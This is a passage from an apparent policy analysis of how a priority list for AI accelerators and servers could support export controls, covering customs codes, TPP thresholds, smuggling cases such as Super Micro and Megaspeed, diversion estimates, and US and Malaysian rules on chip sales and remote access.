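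Naming models is easier for the customs officer, who only has to compare a label with a list, but a maker can release a new model the next day. A list from October 2022 that named the A100 and H100 would have missed the A800 and H800 until somebody added them. The agreement could define the goods by a TPP threshold, and a technical office could publish the model numbers that exceed it and update them without a new negotiation. An officer who found an unfamiliar model would then have reason to call the office, because the model could exceed the threshold without being on the list yet.

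### The American chip tariff

The American tariff of January 2026 shows how a government can put a technical threshold into a customs declaration. It imposes a 25% duty on certain advanced chips and products that contain them, but only if the goods fall under 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30 and a chip inside meets one of two sets of limits in the Federal Register:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second;
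- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

These ranges fit two products almost exactly. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* notes that the official fact sheet names the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but avoids the duty because its memory bandwidth is only about 3,350 gigabytes per second, compared with the H200's 4,800. Blackwell chips, the newer Nvidia generation in the GB300 rack, are too powerful for either range. A priority list would need only a lower limit, but the example shows that customs rules can single out individual chips without naming them.

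The law firm White & Case says in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* that the parameters come from American export control rules. Pillsbury reports that the government adopted a TPP of 21,000 the same week for reviewing chip sales to China. The upper range is close to that figure.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* gives importers a set of additional codes to declare, which is the most useful feature for a priority list. Code 9903.79.01 is for goods that meet the technical limits and owe the duty. Code 9903.79.02 is for goods, such as most gaming PCs, that fall under one of the three tariff codes but do not meet the limits. Seven more codes are for qualifying chips that are exempt because of their use, including one for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for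 AI and others for research, start-ups and repairs.

The importer therefore has to make a statement about performance that customs can later prove false. A vague description such as "computer parts" gives officials much less to check. An export version could require the same statement from sellers, with one code for goods above the limit and another for goods below it. Sellers would seldom have to calculate anything new. Applicants for American export licences for AI chips already have to state the total TPP of each item, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile.

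The president signed the proclamation on 14 January, and importers had to use these codes from the next day. The United States could move this quickly because the codes belong to a part of its tariff schedule for temporary and additional measures, which it can change without asking the World Customs Organization. Other countries don't recognise the codes, so the parties to an agreement would have to adopt equivalent ones.

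The tariff has gaps that a priority list would need to close. It omits 8542.31 and 8542.32, so it doesn't cover loose accelerators or separate HBM, and it also leaves out network switches. Importers declare the codes themselves and can avoid the 25% tariff by choosing the wrong one, and a smuggler has an even stronger reason to lie. Codes for intended use are also much harder to check than codes for performance, because an officer can look up an H200 but can't see at the border whether it will end up in a research laboratory.

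### How many false alarms?

A calculation using only assumed figures shows how much difference such a declaration could make for 8471.50, the code that covers both AI racks and gaming PCs. Suppose a country exports 100,000 consignments under this code in a year, and 2,000 of them contain servers above the list's TPP limit. Smugglers are diverting 20 of those 2,000. They declare 15 correctly as AI servers, using a front company to hide the real buyer, and disguise the other five as ordinary computers. Suppose also that officers find a red flag in 80% of diverted consignments and 5% of lawful ones.

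| Customs selects | Consignments selected | Diverted | False alarms | Selected per diverted consignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything under 8471.50 | 100,000 | 20 | 99,980 | 5,000 |
| Goods declared above the TPP limit | 1,995 | 15 | 1,980 | 133 |
| Goods above the limit, with a red flag | 111 | 12 | 99 | About 9 |

Most customs services could not examine 100,000 consignments closely. If this one could examine 2,000, chosen at random from everything under 8471.50, it would reach an average of 0.4 diverted consignments a year. With the technical declaration, it could examine all 1,995 and reach 15, assuming nobody learns to evade the declaration. If smugglers disguised 15 of their 20 consignments as ordinary computers, officers would reach only five, still more than ten times as many as with random selection.

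The result depends most on how much of the trade under the code is AI hardware. If AI servers made up half of the consignments, the declaration would remove only about half of the false alarms. AI servers probably make up a much smaller share of consignments, which are what officers inspect, than of the code's value. Their share of the value may well be large, because one rack costs as much as a thousand or more gaming PCs. Under 8542.31, which covers the processors in many cheap devices, AI hardware should make up an even smaller share of consignments, so a threshold should help more there.

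Catching the five disguised consignments would require a different kind of check, such as comparing weight and value or opening a random sample of shipments declared as ordinary computers. The 1,980 remaining false alarms are harder to reduce. They are correctly described AI servers going to lawful buyers, and no improvement in the technical description would remove them, because a diverted server is physically identical to a lawful one.

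## What evidence could replace recovered weapons?

A circuit board from a wrecked missile shows investigators which goods Russia needs for its weapons and proves that those goods reached a user who was not supposed to have them. A list of AI hardware would need both kinds of evidence, but nothing in AI development supplies both at once.

Choosing which goods to list is the easier part. Investigators had to open a Shahed drone to find out which converter it used, but anyone can read what an accelerator can do in its maker's specifications. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts 22 notable models that came entirely from China and whose hardware was known, only two of which were trained on Chinese chips. Such evidence shows that foreign accelerators matter without anyone having to recover hardware, though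 Chinese chips may have caught up somewhat since then.

Proving diversion is much harder. A smuggled accelerator sits in a data centre that outsiders can't enter, and a finished model doesn't show where its developer's chips were. Even proof that a Chinese company had trained a model on Nvidia's best chips would not prove smuggling, because the company could have rented them abroad. American export rules generally allowed such rentals in April 2026, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research organisation Epoch AI. Investigators therefore have to intercept the hardware in transit or find a gap in somebody's records.

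### Seizures and court files

A seizure comes closest to debris, because investigators have the goods in their hands. Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, an affidavit by an agent of BIS, describes one in New Jersey. In May 2025 an undercover agent watched two men in a warehouse stick new labels over the Nvidia labels on baseboards, which are boards that hold several GPUs. The new labels carried the brand name Sandkyan, which appears to be invented. BIS detained goods worth about $30.3 million:

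- 91 baseboards with eight H200 GPUs each;
- 20 baseboards with A100 GPUs;
- 31 Super Micro servers;
- 14 boxes of H200 units whose exact specifications the agents could not establish;
- 23 Nvidia baseboards of unknown model.

A list could use this evidence directly, because it includes model names and shows how smugglers describe the goods. A New York shipping company that handled goods from the same network had declared "adapters" bound for Canada, claimed they needed no licence and left the control classification field blank. Customs officers elsewhere could look for the same pattern. But smugglers can easily spoil the evidence. Six months after the seizure, the affidavit still listed no model for the 23 unknown baseboards because somebody had altered their labels.

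The goods in New Jersey had not left the United States, so the seizure proves only an attempt to export them. Court files can sometimes provide evidence of delivery. In a connected case, The Wire China reports, Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global, a Houston firm, on 15 January 2025. Two days later, Hao Global's owner paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards, which held 800 H100 and 1,600 H200 GPUs. He and his firm pleaded guilty that October, and the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* puts the actual and attempted exports at $160 million or more. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of Hao Global's chips as having reached China.

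Court files would also suit an international list because they are public, unlike the evidence behind the codes on the Common High Priority List. A government without access to American intelligence could use them to check why a product was listed.

### Sellers' records and the Megaspeed investigation

Unlike the mass-produced parts in missiles, accelerators have serial numbers, and the advanced ones also contain a unique cryptographic key, so a maker can in principle match a seized chip with its first buyer. Later sales are harder to trace. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that Nvidia's chips also reach customers through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers. Tracking every chip through all of them would not be feasible, and some of the paperwork may be forged.

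The best-known use of sellers' records concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice departments published a joint account of their investigation. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Commerce opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Commerce agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed an executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department later led a criminal investigation. The Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* reports that the departments say they found suspicious activity through their own monitoring of possible chip diversion.

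This account is useful as a description of procedure but is weak evidence of diversion. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the departments announced no charges and did not identify the items involved, so the account gave no basis for adding any product to a list or raising its priority.

According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. The missing 50,000 could be in China, in storage, or at a site that Nvidia didn't count. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. When the allegations appeared in 2025, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

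Records of failed sales would help too. The Department of Justice describes an October 2023 order for servers, supposedly for a company in Thailand. The sale fell through after the maker of the chips in 600 of the servers tried and failed to verify the Thai user. A few months later, one of the defendants ordered another 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company and signed a certificate that it was the end user, but that sale also failed. Sellers may be reluctant to report customers they still hope to keep, but if they did report such cases, a list's administrators would learn which products smugglers want before any were smuggled.

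### On-site checks and the Super Micro case

An inspector who visits a data centre can count servers and compare serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective, but they also discuss the case that best shows how it can fail.

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that the men had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that many of these went on to China in unmarked boxes. It alleges that when Super Micro's auditors came in August 2025, they saw thousands of "dummy" servers, replicas that did not work. Before a Commerce Department inspection planned for December, a surveillance camera recorded one of the accused,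 Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker allegedly using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers so that they could move them onto the replicas.

The alleged deception went beyond the hardware. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, mentions a "friendly" auditor and false leases that made the buyer appear to have enough data-centre space for its purchases. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

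Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Super Micro is not a defendant. The case against the other two defendants remains unproven. Wally Liaw, the company's co-founder, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and the third man was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

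Counting boxes and labels is poor evidence that the hardware is still there. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and look for signs that somebody has moved the labels. Inspectors also need to know what hardware they should find. American export records show how much a company has received over time, not what it has now. Most buyers don't have to keep an inventory, though data centres in one American programme must keep one and report twice a year.

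With a declared inventory, inspectors could ask for particular chips without visiting. Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or a similar office. If a fraction $f$ of the declared chips is missing, the chance that $n$ requests hit at least one missing chip is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If 50,000 of 136,000 chips (about 37%) really were missing, ten requests would have a 99% chance of exposing the gap. If only 1% were missing, ten requests would have about a 10% chance, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 300 requests. The method is therefore good at catching a front company that resells much of what it buys, but much worse at catching a real data centre that sells a few chips on the side. Discovering that a chip is missing also doesn't reveal where it went, and an owner might send back a different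 chip with a copied serial number.

### Markets, tenders and trade data

Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so sellers advertise. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Taken at face value, they offered about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may have advertised the same stock, and some may have had none.

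Resale prices also provide some evidence. Epoch AI puts them at up to twice what the maker charges, and in one case hardware worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. A high premium suggests that Chinese buyers want a product and cannot easily get it legally. A low premium is harder to interpret, because it could mean weak demand or very successful smuggling. This evidence might also disappear if China joined an AI agreement and banned the resale of diverted chips, because sellers would have to stop advertising.

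Procurement notices, in which armies, universities and state companies ask for bids, would be better evidence of who wants a product. A notice may name the exact accelerator and the institution that intends to use it, and a later award notice may name the supplier and the price. Neither notice proves that the chips were delivered, and the chips might have been in the country before the controls began. Institutions that want to hide their purchases can also stop publishing notices, or ask for "a server" without naming a model.

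Mirror statistics are more useful here than they are for Russia, because both sides publish figures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Some of the gap may be innocent, because import statistics usually give the country where goods were made. A Malaysian server that travelled through Singapore could therefore appear in China's figures for Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for China. A list's administrators can use the data to identify which route deserves attention, but not which accelerators were in the servers.

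### How much computing power is missing?

Epoch AI has combined evidence of this kind into an estimate for the period up to the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100 equivalents, roughly a third of China's total, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. H100 equivalents measure computing power, so a newer and faster chip counts as more than one.

The estimate combines two calculations. For diversion, Epoch AI added up the known cases, which involve about 157,000 chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. It then subtracted an allowance for false reports and chips that never arrived, and added one for undetected smuggling. For resale, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. The seller counts come from press investigations, and the assumed annual volume per seller ranges from about 200 to 12,000 chips. Epoch AI ran both calculations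 many times with random values from these ranges and averaged the results.

| Calculation | Median, H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion cases | About 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale market | About 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | About 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% is detected, with a median of 25% (a note to the same study gives the upper end as 60%). It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases delivered 150,000 H100 equivalents to China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.5 million at 10%.

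Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for almost 90% of the computing power in the known cases, and one of the two has not led to charges. CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 is close to Epoch AI's 169,000, but this agreement offers limited reassurance because Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS.

Even the low end of the estimate would justify a list, since 290,000 H100 equivalents are enough for several very large clusters. The estimate is less helpful for deciding which hardware to list. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's newest generation made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025, but it inferred this share from the same few cases and press reports.

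### Nvidia modules in Russian drones

The Nvidia Jetson Orin is the one direct overlap between AI hardware and the debris of the war. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in 2025 that the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for targets by itself, carried a small Chinese computer built around a Jetson Orin. Ukrainian accounts of a new version of the Shahed also mention one. These modules are meant for robots, cameras and other machines that run a trained AI model on little power.

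Jetson Orin modules are much less powerful than data-centre accelerators. Nvidia advertises up to 275 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the strongest one, but that figure assumes sparsity. Without sparsity, the module reaches about 138 trillion, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 1,100. This is 7% of an H100's TPP and below every TPP limit in 3A090.a and 3A090.b.

The supply chains differ too. A drone factory needs one small module per drone and can buy them from electronics dealers, much like the other parts on the Common High Priority List. Developers buy data-centre accelerators by the thousand, usually in servers far too heavy for a drone to carry. The finds are a good reason to watch Jetson modules bound for Russia, but they are not evidence that anyone has diverted an H100. Adding "Nvidia processors" to a list in response would mostly create false alarms.

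### A rule for adding and removing items

No government seems to have published a rule of evidence for an AI hardware list. One possibility is to let technical evidence decide what is on the list, and evidence of diversion decide how closely officials check it:

- Add a product when its specifications exceed the agreed limit, or when accelerators above the limit depend on it, as they do on HBM. No proof of smuggling is necessary.
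- Move it to a higher tier when two independent pieces of evidence point to diversion in the past two years. At least one must be a seizure, a conviction or guilty plea, or a failed inspection.
- Move it down after two years without such evidence, but only if inspectors carried out enough checks to have had a fair chance of finding some.
- Remove it when it no longer adds much computing power compared with newer products.

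Under this rule, the H200 would be in the higher tier because of the New Jersey seizure and Sun's plea in a separate case. Nvidia's newer B200 would qualify because of the same plea and the Chinese resale market. The Megaspeed investigation would not yet count as evidence for any product, and the Jetson Orin would never make the list.

The rule would also be slow, as the B200 shows. The alleged diversion of B200 servers began in April 2025, and Sun pleaded guilty 18 months later, whereas the Shahed's converter reached Ukrainian investigators within about 14 weeks. Relying on indictments would save seven months, at the risk of acting on charges that later fail. Most of the evidence would also come from American investigators and courts. China might well reject it, and American courts rarely have reason to deal with diverted Huawei chips.

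The rule is weakest when it moves a product down the list, because successful smuggling leaves no seizure or court case. If smugglers ran three separate operations with the same accelerator in two years, and the chance of discovering each one equaled one of Epoch AI's detection rates, investigators would miss all three less than 1% of the time at a rate of 80%, but 73% of the time at 10%. In the second case, the list would lower the accelerator's priority while the smuggling continued.

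## What would a list add to existing AI chip controls?

The Common High Priority List is useful partly because the United States requires a licence to send any of more than 2,600 industrial goods to Russia, and exporters can use the list's 50 codes to see which of them to worry about first. AI hardware needs much less sorting, because a handful of American control classifications already single out the accelerators that matter, and Malaysia has copied the main ones into its own rules. A priority list for AI hardware would therefore have to do more than identify the most important items.

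### American licences and the guidance of May 2025

American rules require a licence to send chips in category 3A090, or computers in 4A090 that contain them, to China and most of the Middle East. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that the requirement also depends on who owns the buyer. A shipment to a Singapore company with a Chinese parent needs the same permission as one to a company in Shanghai. Paragraphs of the rules with numbers ending in ".z" cover products that are classified in another category, such as encryption equipment, but contain equally powerful chips.

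In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended the licence requirement for the most advanced chips to the whole world. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it, and BIS issued three pieces of guidance at the same time:

- a warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules;
- a policy statement on data centres that train AI models for companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo;
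- advice to companies on how to prevent the diversion of advanced chips.

The policy statement treats such training as a red flag, wherever the data centre is, because the model could help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trains such a model could end up on the Entity List. The supplier therefore has to ask what its customer will do with the chips and for whom, because it can't learn this from a description of the goods.

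### Malaysia's copy of the American categories

Two months later Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, issued its own control in the *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025). Its category 3U090 has the same four combinations of TPP and performance density as the American 3A090.a and 3A090.b, the same exemption for weaker chips not meant for data centres, and the same worked example for calculating TPP. Category 4U090 corresponds to 4A090, and paragraphs ending in "u" serve the same purpose as the American ".z" paragraphs.

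However, Malaysia's categories were already out of date when they took effect on 14 July 2025. MITI's limits match those in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), but the United States had amended its categories since then. It added HBM in December 2024, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) summarises, while Malaysia's annex has no entry for memory. The annex also lacks the later American presumption that certain advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a unless somebody shows otherwise.

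The two countries also attach different duties to the same chips. Suppose a trader in Johor wants to send 64 Nvidia H200s to a chatbot company in Shenzhen. Under American rules, the trader needs a re-export licence because of the destination, whatever the company plans to do with them. Malaysia's directive uses a catch-all power against weapons of mass destruction. The trader must notify the ministry 30 days ahead only if he knows or reasonably suspects that the chips will support such weapons or their delivery systems. He would have little reason to suspect that of a chatbot company.

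In practice MITI, the trade ministry, expects more. Its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* tells exporters to submit an assessment form whenever a product meets the technical limits, or when they can't tell whether it does. Officials then decide whether the shipment needs a permit. Exporters give the end user, the final destination and any American re-export licence on the form, and the guideline suggests using the American control classification as a reference. Its red flags include large orders from new or unknown companies, shell companies, free zones with no clear onward destination, and more chips than a data centre has an obvious use for.

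A company that deliberately evades the control faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit (about $5 million). That is small compared with the $30.3 million in goods that BIS detained in New Jersey, although individuals also risk up to ten years in prison.

### The American rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a much broader rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect three days later. One part of the rule requires a licence to send AI chips and servers to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the US government sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there (the rule, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

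Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need this licence, provided the supplier reports monthly on what it has sent them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the contents of the report: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the exact control classification, the product name and stock number, the TPP, the quantity and the date. For other recipients, BIS decides case by case and considers how well the country enforces its own export controls.

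Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among the destinations that newly need a licence, whereas other law firms list only the five. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), BIS had given the UAE a more favourable status in July but kept the licence requirement for AI chips, so the requirement was not really new. The exceptions were Emirati government agencies, eight American technology companies and, for 270 days, the Emirati AI firms G42 and Core42.

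The other part of the November rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips or servers are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from countries under a US arms embargo, or from Macau. The embargoed group has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are in China, so the rule still applies when a Chinese company rents through a subsidiary in Singapore.

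An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals about 758 H200s. A Chinese company that rents 94 servers with eight H200s each stays just below the limit, at 11.9 million TPP, and a 95th server would put it over. The rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share work "as a unified whole", so splitting the servers between two such sites doesn't lower the total. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice the limit without a licence as a small order.

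The rule also covers indirect use. Holland & Knight quote its preamble, which extends the licence requirement to data centres whose customers come from unrestricted countries but train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them. A supplier needs a licence if it has reason to know of such an arrangement. This could cover ordinary business, since an American or European developer may well have Chinese customers, who are three steps away from the hardware supplier.

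The rule can also cover chips that have already arrived. If a data centre starts renting more than the permitted amount of computing power to a Chinese company, BIS treats this as a transfer that needs its permission, even if no server has moved. Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to such companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not define "significant" for this purpose. There is an exception for systems that only recommend products or content to users, as online shops do.

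Suppliers have to find out what checks the data centre runs on its customers. If the data centre refuses to say, a careful supplier won't ship, though sources differ on the refusal's legal effect. National Law Review describes it as a red flag that the supplier must resolve, while Holland & Knight, WilmerHale and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) conclude that the supplier is then presumed to know of a forbidden use.

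The rule may not survive in full. BIS used to advise that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, that would give it power over remote access. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule without a new law.

### What officials still can't see

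Malaysia controls exports of AI chips but requires no licence to import them. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Malaysia also does not require data centres to identify their users, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market.

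Johari has also promised to find out whether anyone has re-exported the chips. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* describes his plan to examine shipping manifests and customs declarations. A priority list could help with that search, because MITI's directive defines the goods by TPP and includes no customs codes. Malaysia's July 2026 notification of the control to the World Trade Organization gives "00" instead of a usable tariff code (WTO, 2026). An official who searches a year of declarations for AI servers must start with every computer under 8471.50, including gaming PCs.

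A shared list could connect the three vocabularies. The table shows what such a list might look like for the main kinds of hardware, using the customs codes they are most likely shipped under. No government seems to have published one.

| Hardware | Likely HS code | US category | Malaysian category | Covered by the data-centre rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | 8542.31 | 3A090.a, 3A090.b | 3U090 | Yes |
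| Accelerator boards and AI servers | 8473.30, 8471.50 | 4A090 | 4U090 | Yes |
| HBM shipped alone | 8542.32 | 3A090.c | None | No |
| High-speed switches without controlled chips | 8517.62 | Outside 3A090 and 4A090 | None | No |

With a list, a customs officer could look up the code on the form, ask for the model and learn which permit to request. A single shared list would also be easier to keep up to date than a separate copy in each country. If Malaysia and the United States had shared one in December 2024, Malaysian officials could have received the entry for HBM at the same time as everyone else. The omission of HBM may matter more in Malaysia than in most countries because Malaysia has a large chip-packaging industry.

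Banks could use the list in a similar way. Katten warns that the November rule may affect anyone who finances data centres abroad, but most loan officers can't tell an AI server from an ordinary one. Most data centres probably don't need a close look. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, thinks the risk is concentrated in sites with many advanced GPUs, particularly those with Chinese customers (The Jakarta Post, *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says*, 2026). With a list of models, a bank could identify these borrowers from their purchase invoices and ask only them its harder questions.

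Category 4A090 already covers servers that contain controlled chips, and under the American rule on foreign-made products, a controlled chip remains controlled after a Taiwanese or Malaysian company builds it into a server. In practice, these servers escape licensing when somebody ships them as ordinary computers. A list would make that easier to notice but would add no legal power, which weakens the argument that it would catch hardware that escapes licensing.

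High-speed switches are the clearer gap in existing controls. A switch contains no accelerator, so neither the American nor the Malaysian AI categories normally apply to it, and the November rule doesn't cover it either. A large order of switches doesn't by itself prove that the buyer has undeclared accelerators, because ordinary data centres buy switches too. But a company that imports enough switches to connect 10,000 accelerators, and has declared no accelerators, should have to explain what the switches are for.

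Johari asked for a list of companies, not goods, which makes Malaysia a weaker argument for a priority list of hardware. He wants the names of Nvidia's customers so that officials can register them and watch whether the equipment leaves. Much of this information already exists, and BIS will receive it in licence applications and, for American-owned recipients, in the monthly reports, which contain almost everything a Malaysian customs officer would want to know. The United States rarely discloses licensing data, so it would have to find a way to share it. Malaysia would then have less need for a priority list. Without the data, Malaysian officials could use a list to learn which goods to look for, but not where to look.

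### Licensed sales to China

A shipment of parts on the Common High Priority List to Russia is almost certainly illegal, but a shipment of H200s to China may have a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify.

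The conditions are fairly demanding. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance, and the Chinese buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. The application must also name remote users from China and seven other places.

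These licences could cover hundreds of thousands of chips. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports on licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November 2026. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, about a quarter. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Tencent (150,000), Baidu (43,000) and BYD (4,000) were approved for all the chips they requested, while Alibaba was approved for 75,000 of about 950,000. All four are now on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military.

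Far fewer chips arrived. A Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). In the three months to October, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments, including those Washington had already approved.

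Before 2026, an H200 in a Chinese data centre was good evidence that somebody had broken American export rules. Now the owner may have bought it legally, so an investigator has to match its serial number with a licensed shipment. A list that names the H200 doesn't help to distinguish licensed chips from unlicensed ones of the same model.

A listed code would still give officers some reason for suspicion, because the January rule allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. BIS kept its presumption of denial for the same chips sent to China from Malaysia, Singapore or any other country. A Malaysian officer who finds H200s bound for Shenzhen therefore has nearly as much reason for suspicion as before the rule. BIS also kept the presumption for all chips above the rule's limits, such as Nvidia's B200, whatever the route.

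A priority list could use this by ranking combinations of product and route instead of products alone. Accelerators above 21,000 TPP bound for China would come first, followed by H200-class chips shipped there from a third country. H200-class chips shipped there directly from the United States would rank lower, and the officer would mainly need to check the licence. But this ranking follows American licensing policy, which changed in December 2025 and could change again. Other governments may hesitate to adopt it in a common list, and China would be very unlikely to accept it.

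### Rented computing

A Chinese developer that rents accelerators in Johor imports no hardware. It sends its data and code over the internet and gets back a trained model, so there is no shipment to China for customs officers to inspect. If the developer goes from 94 servers to 95 and crosses the 12 million TPP limit, the only evidence is the contract and the data centre's usage records. The Common High Priority List could concentrate on goods because Russian drone makers need physical parts, such as capacitors, that they can't rent remotely.

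The accelerators still had to get to Johor, and a list could make those imports easier to find. A government that knows where large numbers of accelerators are also knows where large-scale renting is possible. Malaysia plans to collect this information through a proposed law that would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The government expects to introduce the bill in 2027. Johari says the disclosure will cover only GPUs under American export controls.

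Counting GPUs doesn't show who uses them. In a colocation centre, the operator provides the building, power and cooling, while tenants bring their own servers and may rent them to others. The Jakarta Post also reports Tan's view that these operators may have little idea who the final users are, and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites the view of Tom's Hardware, a technology site, that even the number of accelerators is "virtually impossible" to work out from power use alone.

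The existing checks depend on customer records, which customs declarations don't show. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers and limits Chinese business to 49% of their services. That limit may be related to an older American control. In the November rule, BIS stated that the control already applied to chips shipped on behalf of a Chinese company, including when that company remotely used more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. BIS advised companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves.

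### Inspectors and location checks

Writing a priority list would take little work, since a few officials could draw up a concordance in weeks. Most of the work would come when customs officers act on it. In the earlier made-up example of 100,000 computer consignments, a technical declaration left 1,995 for officers to examine, of which 15 were diverted. At half a day each, the examinations would take about 1,000 working days a year, or four to five full-time officers.

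The same staff could inspect data centres instead. By November 2026, 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects were operating. If each visit takes two inspectors one week, including preparation and the report, visiting all 55 twice a year would take 220 working weeks, or about five full-time inspectors. Starting with the sites that have many advanced GPUs would probably require fewer people. At each site, a random check of a few serial numbers would usually expose a company that had resold much of its stock.

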